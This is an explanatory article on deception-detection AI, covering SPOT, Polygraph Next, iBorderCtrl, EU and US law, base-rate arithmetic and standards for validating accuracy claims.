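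Results from ordinary operations were no more encouraging. Over two years at 49 airports, officers referred about 61,000 passengers for extra screening. About 8,700 of these were then referred to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6% of the 61,000. The figures don't measure how many dangerous passengers the officers missed. GAO also reviewed an airport study from another country, which suggests that such officers may respond to physical appearance as well as behaviour. Passengers selected for their behaviour were more likely to face further questioning than passengers selected at random, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared those selected for behaviour with passengers of similar physical appearance. The researchers attributed the initial difference largely to profiling.

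Congress withheld $25 million from TSA until it reported on its evidence. The agency cut its list of signs to 36 and sent GAO 178 sources in support. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 137 of them were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. Only three provided valid evidence, and together they supported eight of the 36 signs. TSA ended the separate programme in 2017 and moved its officers into ordinary screening. GAO notes that its recommendation was only one of several reasons for the change.

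The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work*, an opinion piece from December 2026, presents SPOT as a warning about AI lie detectors. The lesson about validation applies to these tools, but the evidence on accuracy doesn't apply directly, because GAO was judging unaided human observers. In its 2013 report, GAO called research on automated tools and special interview techniques more promising, though it noted that the automated tools were at an early stage.

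### The Pentagon's new polygraph

The Pentagon's plan is at a much earlier stage. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*, reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people for security clearances, asked for $30.3 million over five years for a programme called Polygraph Next. It wanted $6.42 million for 2027, and Congress had not approved the request by late September 2026. The budget document mentions automated scoring, machine learning and "standoff sensing" (taking physical measurements without attaching anything to the person).

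Declassified slides and earlier statements suggested that the tools would analyse faces, voices and text. After journalists asked about criticism of this, the agency said the work did not involve facial action coding, micro-expressions, vocal analysis, generative AI or large language models, according to *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026). The agency said it would keep monitoring such technologies, but it did not address other AI models, described in the slides, that look for deceptive patterns in speech and writing.

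The statement does not rule out cameras. In 2023 another Pentagon unit picked Presage Technologies and Altec Research to develop prototypes. Presage says it can work out a person's pulse and breathing rate from ordinary video, while Altec's device tracks head movement, pore activity and the temperature of facial skin. None of these measurements is facial action coding, and none shows by itself that a person is lying.

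### What the sellers can point to

Few sellers' claims can be traced to a study that outsiders can examine. The clearest example of one that can is Silent Talker Ltd's 75% accuracy figure, which comes from the 32-person experiment. According to Breyer, researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University sold the technology behind iBorderCtrl through this company. The EU paid for the project, and the product's developers ran both that test and the later one on 100 people. The figures may be correct, but the developers had a financial interest in them and no independent group had repeated the work.

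Converus, a company in Utah, sells EyeDetect, which uses an infrared camera to record pupil size and eye movements while a person answers questions on a screen. It measures the eyes rather than facial expressions, but the evidence for it has the same problem. A member of the company's advisory board said in 2020 that he didn't use the system because the database was "still relatively small" and came mostly from one laboratory. The Intercept (2023) quotes him as saying he was reluctant to use it in the field until other people had replicated the results.

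The US government has since paid for some of that work. Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization* traces it through budget documents. Tests at the Defense Intelligence Agency had mixed results, and the vetting agency then commissioned a national laboratory to write a new, government-owned algorithm for turning eye measurements into a verdict. Congress added $3 million in 2023, and further trials were planned in Texas with a different population, as the adviser's objection called for. Accuracy figures for the company's version don't apply to the new algorithm, because it is a different classifier. The agency says it uses rigorous scientific practices and will report its results to decision-makers, but this is not a commitment to publish them.

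Hiring software is harder to assess in this way because sellers rarely describe it as a lie detector. HireVue's system compared applicants with a client's best employees, so its ground truth was success at work, not honesty or emotion. An accuracy figure for predicting success would not show that the software could detect honesty or emotion from an applicant's face. Still, whether such a product counts as a lie detector has become a legal question in Massachusetts.

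### What the EU's AI Act bans and what it allows

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers both selling and using a system for that purpose, and the Commission's guidelines extend it to job applicants. The Act doesn't count physical states such as pain or fatigue as emotions, so software that detects drowsiness in lorry drivers would fall outside the ban even without the safety exception. The preamble justifies the ban partly on scientific grounds, citing the systems' limited reliability and lack of specificity, and the difficulty of generalising from their results.

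It is less clear whether the ban covers lie detection. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, but the ban mentions only emotions. A company that used microgestures to label an applicant deceptive could argue that it had not inferred an emotion. A regulator could answer that the software was detecting stress and labeling it deception.

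The ban doesn't cover travellers or criminal suspects because it applies only in workplaces and schools. The Act classifies polygraphs and similar tools as high-risk when police, migration, asylum or border authorities use them. Emotion recognition systems that aren't banned are also high-risk. This classification doesn't make a tool legal, so an authority still needs a basis in other EU or national law to use it.

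A developer of a high-risk system must test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. The system's accuracy must be "appropriate" to its purpose, and the instructions must state that accuracy and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups. A test on 32 mostly white European volunteers would be hard to defend as representative of travellers from outside the EU. But the Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy or number of participants, and it doesn't explicitly require a confidence interval or a test on people who don't appear in the training data.

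EU law does not always require an outside check. Developers of polygraph-like tools for policing and migration assess their own compliance. The authorities' systems are listed in a section of the EU's database that is closed to the public, so anyone who wants to learn what tests a border tool passed might have to go to court, as Breyer did.

The rules on informing people are also weaker for policing. When the Act was still a proposal, Karathanasis pointed out in *EU iBorderCtrl* that it was unclear when people would learn that they were facing an AI lie detector. The final Act requires users of emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it, but exempts systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes.

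The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, which include border and police polygraphs, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The ban on inferring emotions at work and in education remains in force.

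### US rules on lie detectors and advertising

The US has no equivalent of the AI Act, but the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers from requiring or using lie detectors. The law's definition of a lie detector includes polygraphs, voice stress analysers and any "similar device" used to give an opinion on someone's honesty. It is debatable whether software running on an applicant's own laptop is such a device.

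If it is, the 1988 law is stricter on the software than on the polygraph. Employers may ask for a polygraph test in some situations, such as a theft investigation. But the law defines a polygraph as an instrument that records at least breathing, sweating and heart activity, so a program that records only the face wouldn't qualify for those exceptions. The law fully exempts government employers, so the Pentagon may test its own staff.

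A broader Massachusetts law bars employers from using a lie detector test as a condition of employment. Its definition covers any device whose results are used in "purporting" to detect deception or verify honesty, so it includes devices that don't work. Employers must also print a notice about the law on job applications.

In *Baker v. CVS Health*, a man who had applied for a job with the pharmacy chain relied on this law. He alleged that software had analysed his HireVue video interview for signs of traits such as integrity, and that CVS had not given him the required notice. In February 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, without deciding whether the software was a lie detector or whether it was accurate. A company in this position has a reason not to boast that its software detects dishonest applicants, because that would help a plaintiff prove his case.

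Accuracy matters most directly in advertising law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. If an advertisement refers to tests, the company must have tests that show what the advertisement claims. But the FTC doesn't approve products in advance, and a buyer may rely on a false accuracy figure for years before the agency acts.

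Two FTC cases involved other kinds of AI but raised similar problems. In 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, a seller of facial recognition software, of claiming to have trained its system on millions of faces when it had used images of about 100,000 people and created variants of those images. Counting the variants as separate faces is like counting video clips as separate participants. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised a program for recognising AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the program was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text, because its developers had built it for academic writing. A company can therefore face a complaint for advertising a general accuracy that its program achieves on only one kind of material.

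### Should agencies be allowed to run pilots?

Supporters of pilots argue, with good reason, that laboratory volunteers don't resemble travellers, so somebody has to collect data at real borders. Human officers are unreliable too. GAO puts their accuracy at about 54%, and their referral rates under SPOT ranged from none to 26 per 160 hours worked. Software at least applies the same rule to everyone, even if it makes more mistakes about some groups than others. Refusing all field research would leave the officers in place and their errors largely unmeasured.

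Opponents reply that travellers bear the risk while developers and agencies get the benefit. The iBorderCtrl project argued on its website that discrimination couldn't occur because the test was voluntary. But travellers may not feel free to refuse a border guard's request, and a program can make more mistakes about some groups than others even if everyone tested has volunteered. Petra Molnar, a migration lawyer quoted in EDRi's *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments*, called for stricter governance, arguing that border experiments do real harm.

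Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik object to screening everyone because liars are rare. If the laboratory averages held for each traveller as a whole and one traveller in 1,000 were lying, a million interviews would correctly flag about 740 liars and wrongly flag about 244,000 honest people. This is an argument against deployment more than against research, but it also applies to a pilot that shows its scores to guards, since that is a small deployment.

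The AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to test them in real conditions before sale if a supervising authority approves. Tests can normally last no more than six months, which can be extended once. Participants must give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. In police work, developers may skip consent if asking for it would prevent the test, provided the test doesn't harm the people involved and their data are deleted afterwards.

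These conditions limit the harm a pilot can do, but they don't ensure that anyone learns from it. The case for iBorderCtrl's pilot was that research needs field data, yet the project didn't count how many travellers it flagged. If the project had withheld the scores from the guards and published the share of honest volunteers flagged, the travellers would have faced less risk and the Commission would have learned more.

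## What must be shown before an accuracy claim can be relied on?

A buyer needs to know how common lying is among the people to be screened, as well as how accurate the classifier is. In a laboratory where half the people lie, 75% of those flagged by a classifier like the one in the border experiment would be liars. If one traveller in 1,000 lies, that share falls to about 0.3%. The accuracy figure should come from a test that resembles the intended use and includes several hundred people.

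### What share of flags are right?

Let s be the sensitivity, c the specificity and b the base rate, which is the share of people who are lying. Among N travellers, Nb are liars, and the program flags sNb of them. The other N(1 − b) are honest, and it flags (1 − c)N(1 − b) of those. Dividing the flagged liars by everyone flagged gives:

share of flags that are right = sb / (sb + (1 − c)(1 − b))

The border experiment's average accuracy was 73.66% for liars and 75.55% for truth-tellers. If those rates held for whole travellers, and 100 out of 100,000 travellers lied, the program would flag about 74 liars and 24,400 honest people.

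| Share of travellers who lie | Share of flags that are right | Honest people flagged per liar flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,319 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 332 |
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 33 |
| 1 in 20 | 14% | 6 |
| 1 in 4 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 in 2 | 75% | 0.3 |

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, who made this calculation for iBorderCtrl, could not find the expected share of liars in the project's public documents.

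A flag multiplies the odds that someone is lying by s/(1 − c), which here is 0.7366/0.2445, or about 3. Odds of 1 to 999 become about 3 to 999, so the flag is some evidence of lying, but the person flagged is still almost certainly not lying.

Being cleared by the border classifier is also weak evidence of honesty, because 99.97% of cleared travellers would be honest, compared with 99.9% of all travellers.

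The calculation also depends on how a system combines a person's answers into a verdict. If the published figures describe single answers and the system's errors are independent, a system that asked 16 questions and flagged anyone with at least one answer classified as deceptive would flag 1 − 0.7555¹⁶, or 99%, of honest travellers.

Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph with an AUC of 0.90, which is better than the evidence supported. A threshold low enough to catch eight spies also flags 1,598 loyal employees. A higher threshold flags only 39, but eight spies pass.

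### What does a second check cost?

Keeley Crockett, one of the border system's developers, said the system "does not make a fully automated decision" but gives a risk score, according to Eurasia Review's *EU Set To Test AI Guards To Protect External Borders*. Officers would then examine higher-risk travellers more closely.

Using a weak test this way is reasonable if the second check is much better. Suppose officers search the luggage of everyone flagged, and the search exposes 90% of the liars and wrongly implicates 1% of the honest people. Of the 74 liars and 24,400 honest people flagged, 66 liars and 244 honest people would remain under suspicion, so 21% of the remaining suspects would be liars.

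The second check might instead be an officer's judgement of whether the traveller is lying. People recognise 47% of lies and 61% of truths on average. At those rates, 35 liars and about 9,500 honest people would remain suspects, so only 0.4% of the suspects would be liars. The result could be worse if the officer and the program make the same mistakes, such as suspecting a nervous but honest traveller. The National Research Council noted that doctors usually follow an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one, and that no such follow-up existed for the polygraph.

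At ten minutes each, the 24,500 second checks would take about 4,100 hours, or 55 hours for every liar flagged. Checking the same number of travellers at random would take 167 hours per liar, so the program would make the checks more productive. Whether 55 hours is worthwhile depends on what the liars are hiding and what else the officers could do with the time. The honest travellers would also lose about 4,100 hours in total, and some might miss a train or have to explain themselves to an employer.

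The reply also leaves out the people the program clears. Under the border project's plan, low-risk travellers would get only a short re-evaluation, so the 26 liars the program missed might face less scrutiny than they do now.

A flag can also influence the person who sees it. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) asked 2,040 people to judge written statements about weekend plans, half of them false. People called 19% of the statements lies without a program, and 30% when everyone saw the prediction of a program that was 67% accurate. Of those who chose to pay a small fee for the prediction and were told the statement was a lie, 85% went along with it.

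These judges read text written by strangers, so officers questioning travellers in person may behave differently. Following the program was also sensible when half the statements were lies. If officers followed its flags as readily at a border where one person in 1,000 lies, nearly all their accusations would be false.

An agency might still want an inaccurate lie detector because people who believe in it may confess or stay away. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably had some value of this kind, but noted that the value comes from people's beliefs about the test, not from its accuracy. It also warned that officials who share those beliefs may relax other security measures. An accuracy figure is not evidence of deterrence, so an agency that wants deterrence should measure it directly.

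### How to design an adequate test

Before the test, the developers should finish the program, record its version and hand it over, so that they can't adjust it after seeing the results. Cross-validation can't replace this step. Wilimitis and Walsh (2023) explain in *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation* that developers normally train the final program on all their data after cross-validation. Later updates would also need testing.

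Someone with no stake in the result should run the test. The National Research Council recommended that organisations with no responsibility for detecting deception, and no commitment to a particular technique, manage a substantial part of the research.

The test participants should be new to the program and come from the population it will judge. For a land border, that means travellers of different ages and nationalities, filmed at the crossing with the cameras the agency will use. This rules out person leakage and scores that hold only for students filmed in one room. If the researchers stage the lies, they should decide at random who lies and ask everyone the same questions. Sex, age and lighting can then predict the label only by chance, though simple baselines are still a useful control.

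The researchers must establish who lied without using the program's output. If officers question every flagged traveller until some confess but send everyone else home, the confessions confirm the flags and nobody discovers the liars who were cleared. The program could miss most liars and still have a nearly perfect record. The National Research Council found that field studies of the polygraph often included cases whose outcomes the examination had influenced. At a border, officers could avoid this by searching every volunteer's luggage after the interview without knowing the program's score.

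The developers should also set the thresholds before testing, along with the rule that combines several answers into a verdict on one person, so that they can't pick the ones that give the best score.

Results must include the cases a program leaves undecided, or it could look accurate by judging only the easiest people. How to count these cases depends on what would happen to the people involved. For example, an honest traveller the program can't classify counts as a false alarm if officers would search everyone in that group, while a liar it can't classify counts as a miss if officers would let the group through.

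Results for separate groups can reveal errors that an average hides. An overall specificity of 75% could mean 85% for two thirds of travellers and 55% for the rest. Such a gap is a realistic concern because the National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people who belong to stigmatised groups, or whom others believe to be guilty, may react to a polygraph test as liars are expected to.

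Some of the liars in the test should know how the program works and have a good reason to beat it. A test on unprepared volunteers can't show how well the program detects a smuggler who has practised in front of a webcam.

Finally, the researchers should compare the program with what the agency does now. In the border example, they could compare officers working alone, officers who see the program's scores, and random searches. Testing the program alone doesn't show how accurate officers will be when they use it. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, people who automatically received a program's predictions were right 56% of the time, compared with 46% for people without them and 67% for the program itself.

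### How many people does the test need?

To measure a rate near p to within a margin E, with 95% confidence, researchers need about this many independent people:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

Estimating a sensitivity near 75% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires about 290 liars (3.84 × 0.1875/0.0025). Estimating a specificity near 75% with the same precision requires about 290 truth-tellers as well, and extra clips of the same people cannot make up for having fewer people.

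| Aim | People needed |
|---|---|
| Measure a sensitivity near 75% to within 10 points | 72 liars |
| Measure it to within 5 points | 290 liars |
| Measure it to within 3 points | 800 liars |
| Show that false alarms are below 1%, if none occur | 300 truth-tellers |
| Show that false alarms are below 0.1%, if none occur | 3,000 truth-tellers |

The last two rows use a different calculation. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of no false alarms among n honest people is (1 − f)ⁿ. For n = 300 and f = 1%, that chance is about 5%, so a classifier with no false alarms among 300 honest people could still have a true rate of about 1%. At that rate, with a sensitivity of 75% and one liar per 1,000 travellers, only 7% of the travellers flagged would be lying. For half of them to be lying, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.075%. Supporting a claim of that rate would take a test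 on about 4,000 honest people with no false alarms.

Comparing two groups or methods takes more people than measuring the accuracy of one. With 290 truth-tellers in each of two ethnic groups, the margin of error on the difference in specificity is about 7 points, so researchers could easily miss a 5-point gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a method that catches 75% of liars and one that catches 70%, they would need about 1,250 liars for each method. They could use fewer if they tested both methods on the same people.

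If one in 1,000 travellers lied, researchers would have to observe about 290,000 people at a border to find 290 liars, and officers would have to establish the truth about each traveller. Researchers will therefore usually have to stage the lies and accept some doubt about whether real liars behave the same way.

Specificity is much easier to measure in the field. When liars are rare, nearly everyone the program flags is honest, so the share of travellers flagged almost equals the false-alarm rate. In the example with 100,000 travellers, the program flags 24.50% of everyone and 24.45% of the honest people. An agency can therefore estimate the false-alarm rate from a few hundred ordinary travellers without finding out who lied, if it is confident that few did.

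### Which medical standards apply?

Medical researchers have written detailed rules for reporting tests of this kind. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives a 27-item checklist for programs that predict a diagnosis or a future illness. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers studies that compare an AI diagnosis with the best available evidence of who is ill.

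Much of TRIPOD+AI applies to lie detection unchanged. Researchers should justify the number of participants, explain how they chose thresholds, describe differences between the training and test data, and give confidence intervals, including for important groups. TRIPOD+AI also defines test data as data from people who don't appear in the training data and who represent the population the program will be used on.

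*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has 40 items, including a table comparing results with the truth (a confusion matrix), which papers on facial lie detection often omit. Other items need some adapting to apply to facial classifiers.

| What medical researchers report | Equivalent for a deception classifier |
|---|---|
| Reference standard for the diagnosis | How the researchers knew who was lying |
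| Severity of the disease | Type of lie and what the liar had to lose |
| Treatment between the test and the confirmed diagnosis | Questioning between the flag and a confession |
| Indeterminate results | "Unknown" verdicts and clips with no usable face |
| Whether cases are as common as in the population of use | Base rate of lying |

Some items on the two checklists don't apply here, such as the treatments patients have received. Neither checklist has an item on people who try to defeat the test, so a standard for lie detectors would have to add one.

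A complete report can still describe a bad study. Collins and colleagues say that their checklist doesn't measure quality and that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". Reviewers use separate tools to judge the risk of bias. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a 2026 review of dental software, rated a study as high risk if the same patients appeared in its training and test data. The 96% result from the border experiment would get the same rating under that rule. *Clinical Performance and Implementation of AI-Enabled Paediatric Ophthalmic Screening, Triage, Diagnosis*, a review of eye tests for children, also considers whether researchers fixed thresholds in advance and accounted for the similarity of a child's two eyes. Using several clips of one person creates much the same problem.

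Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) provide a more direct check for inflated scores in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. They define leakage as a misleading link between the inputs and the answer, created by how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. They found reports of errors in 17 scientific fields, affecting 329 papers, and sorted the leakage into eight types.

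Most of these types can occur in lie detection. Researchers may have no separate test set, process or select features using all the data, or leave duplicate clips in both the training and test sets. They may use an input that gives away the answer, such as a transcript that mentions the verdict. The same people may appear in training and testing, or the test set may exclude difficult cases. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of an autism study that left out borderline diagnoses, which is similar to dropping a lie detector's "unknown" results. Their remaining type, training on data from after the event being predicted, matters less for a program that judges a statement as someone makes it.

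Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet" with specific arguments that each type of leakage is absent. When they re-examined research on predicting civil wars, they found leakage in every paper that claimed complex programs were better than an older statistical method. Nobody could have found these errors just by reading the papers, so an assessor of a lie detector should see the data and code as well as the report.

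### What to ask, and what the answers justify

A satisfactory answer may justify more research, a monitored trial or actual use. In a monitored trial, the program would score real people, but the scores would stay hidden from anyone making decisions about those people. The organisers would decide in advance what would make them stop the trial, and they would record every result.

The questions below start with the easiest to answer. The least favourable answer limits how far an accuracy claim can be relied on, so a program tested on 2,000 people would still not be ready for a trial if half of them had appeared in its training data.

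| Question | Further research only | Monitored trial | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many different people did it judge? | A few dozen, or unknown | About 300 liars and 300 truth-tellers | Enough to measure errors in each important group |
| Were any of them in the training data? | Yes, or unknown | No | No, and an independent team recruited them |
| Were the program and thresholds fixed first? | No | Yes | Yes, and it is the version on sale |
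| How did the researchers know who lied? | From evidence the program could have influenced | From staged lies or recorded facts | From independent facts, under realistic conditions |
| What happened to undecided cases? | Left out | Reported and counted | Counted according to how staff will treat them |
| Who took part? | Only convenient volunteers | People similar to those it will judge | People from the population of use, including prepared liars |
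| Do error rates differ between groups? | Unknown | No large gap found | Any gap that would matter is ruled out |
| What will a flag lead to, and is that better than current practice? | Unknown | A plausible benefit, given the base rate | A measured benefit that justifies the false alarms and second checks |

A program that passes every test may still be illegal to use. Its accuracy may also change as liars learn about it or the population shifts, so the agency should keep the program's outputs and continue checking a random sample of the people it clears.

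### "92% accurate on 5,000 clips"

Suppose a company advertises a deception classifier to insurers as 92% accurate. If the test clips were independent, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point. Even if the program really caught 92% of liars and cleared 92% of honest people, it might be less useful to an insurer than those figures suggest. If 50 out of 1,000 claimants lie, the program flags 46 liars and 76 honest people, so only 38% of its flags are right.

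The insurer asks how many people were in the test and learns that there were 40, each of whom supplied 125 clips. Twenty people lied in all their clips, and the other 20 told the truth throughout. If the program gives the same result for every clip of a person, the 5,000 clips provide only as much information as 40 independent clips, and the interval runs from 79% to 97%.

Next, the insurer asks whether the people in the test clips were also in the training data. They were, because the company had split the clips at random. The 92% may therefore mostly reflect the program's ability to recognise 40 faces. At the insurer's request, the company repeats the test, holding out each person in turn and giving one verdict per person.

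| | Flagged | Cleared | Undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liars | 14 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Truth-tellers | 4 | 13 | 3 | 20 |

The company now claims 79% accuracy, because the program was right about 27 of the 34 people it judged. Counting the six people it left undecided, it was right about 27 of 40, or 68%, with an interval of 52% to 80%.

The insurer plans to pay undecided claims without further investigation. Under that policy, the program flags 14 of the 20 liars (70% sensitivity) and does not flag 16 of the 20 truth-tellers (80% specificity). Among 1,000 claimants, it would flag 35 liars and 190 honest people, so 16% of its flags would be correct. If the insurer investigated undecided claims instead, sensitivity would rise to 85% and specificity would fall to 65%. It would investigate about 43 liars and 333 honest people, so 11% of those investigated would be liars.

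With only 20 liars, the 70% sensitivity has a confidence interval of 48% to 85%. The company also admits that it adjusted the thresholds on these 40 people, all its own employees. The results could justify paying for a test on several hundred policyholders, but not a trial on real claims. Until then, an accurate brochure would read: "In a test on 40 of our employees, the program was right about 27, wrong about seven and undecided about six."
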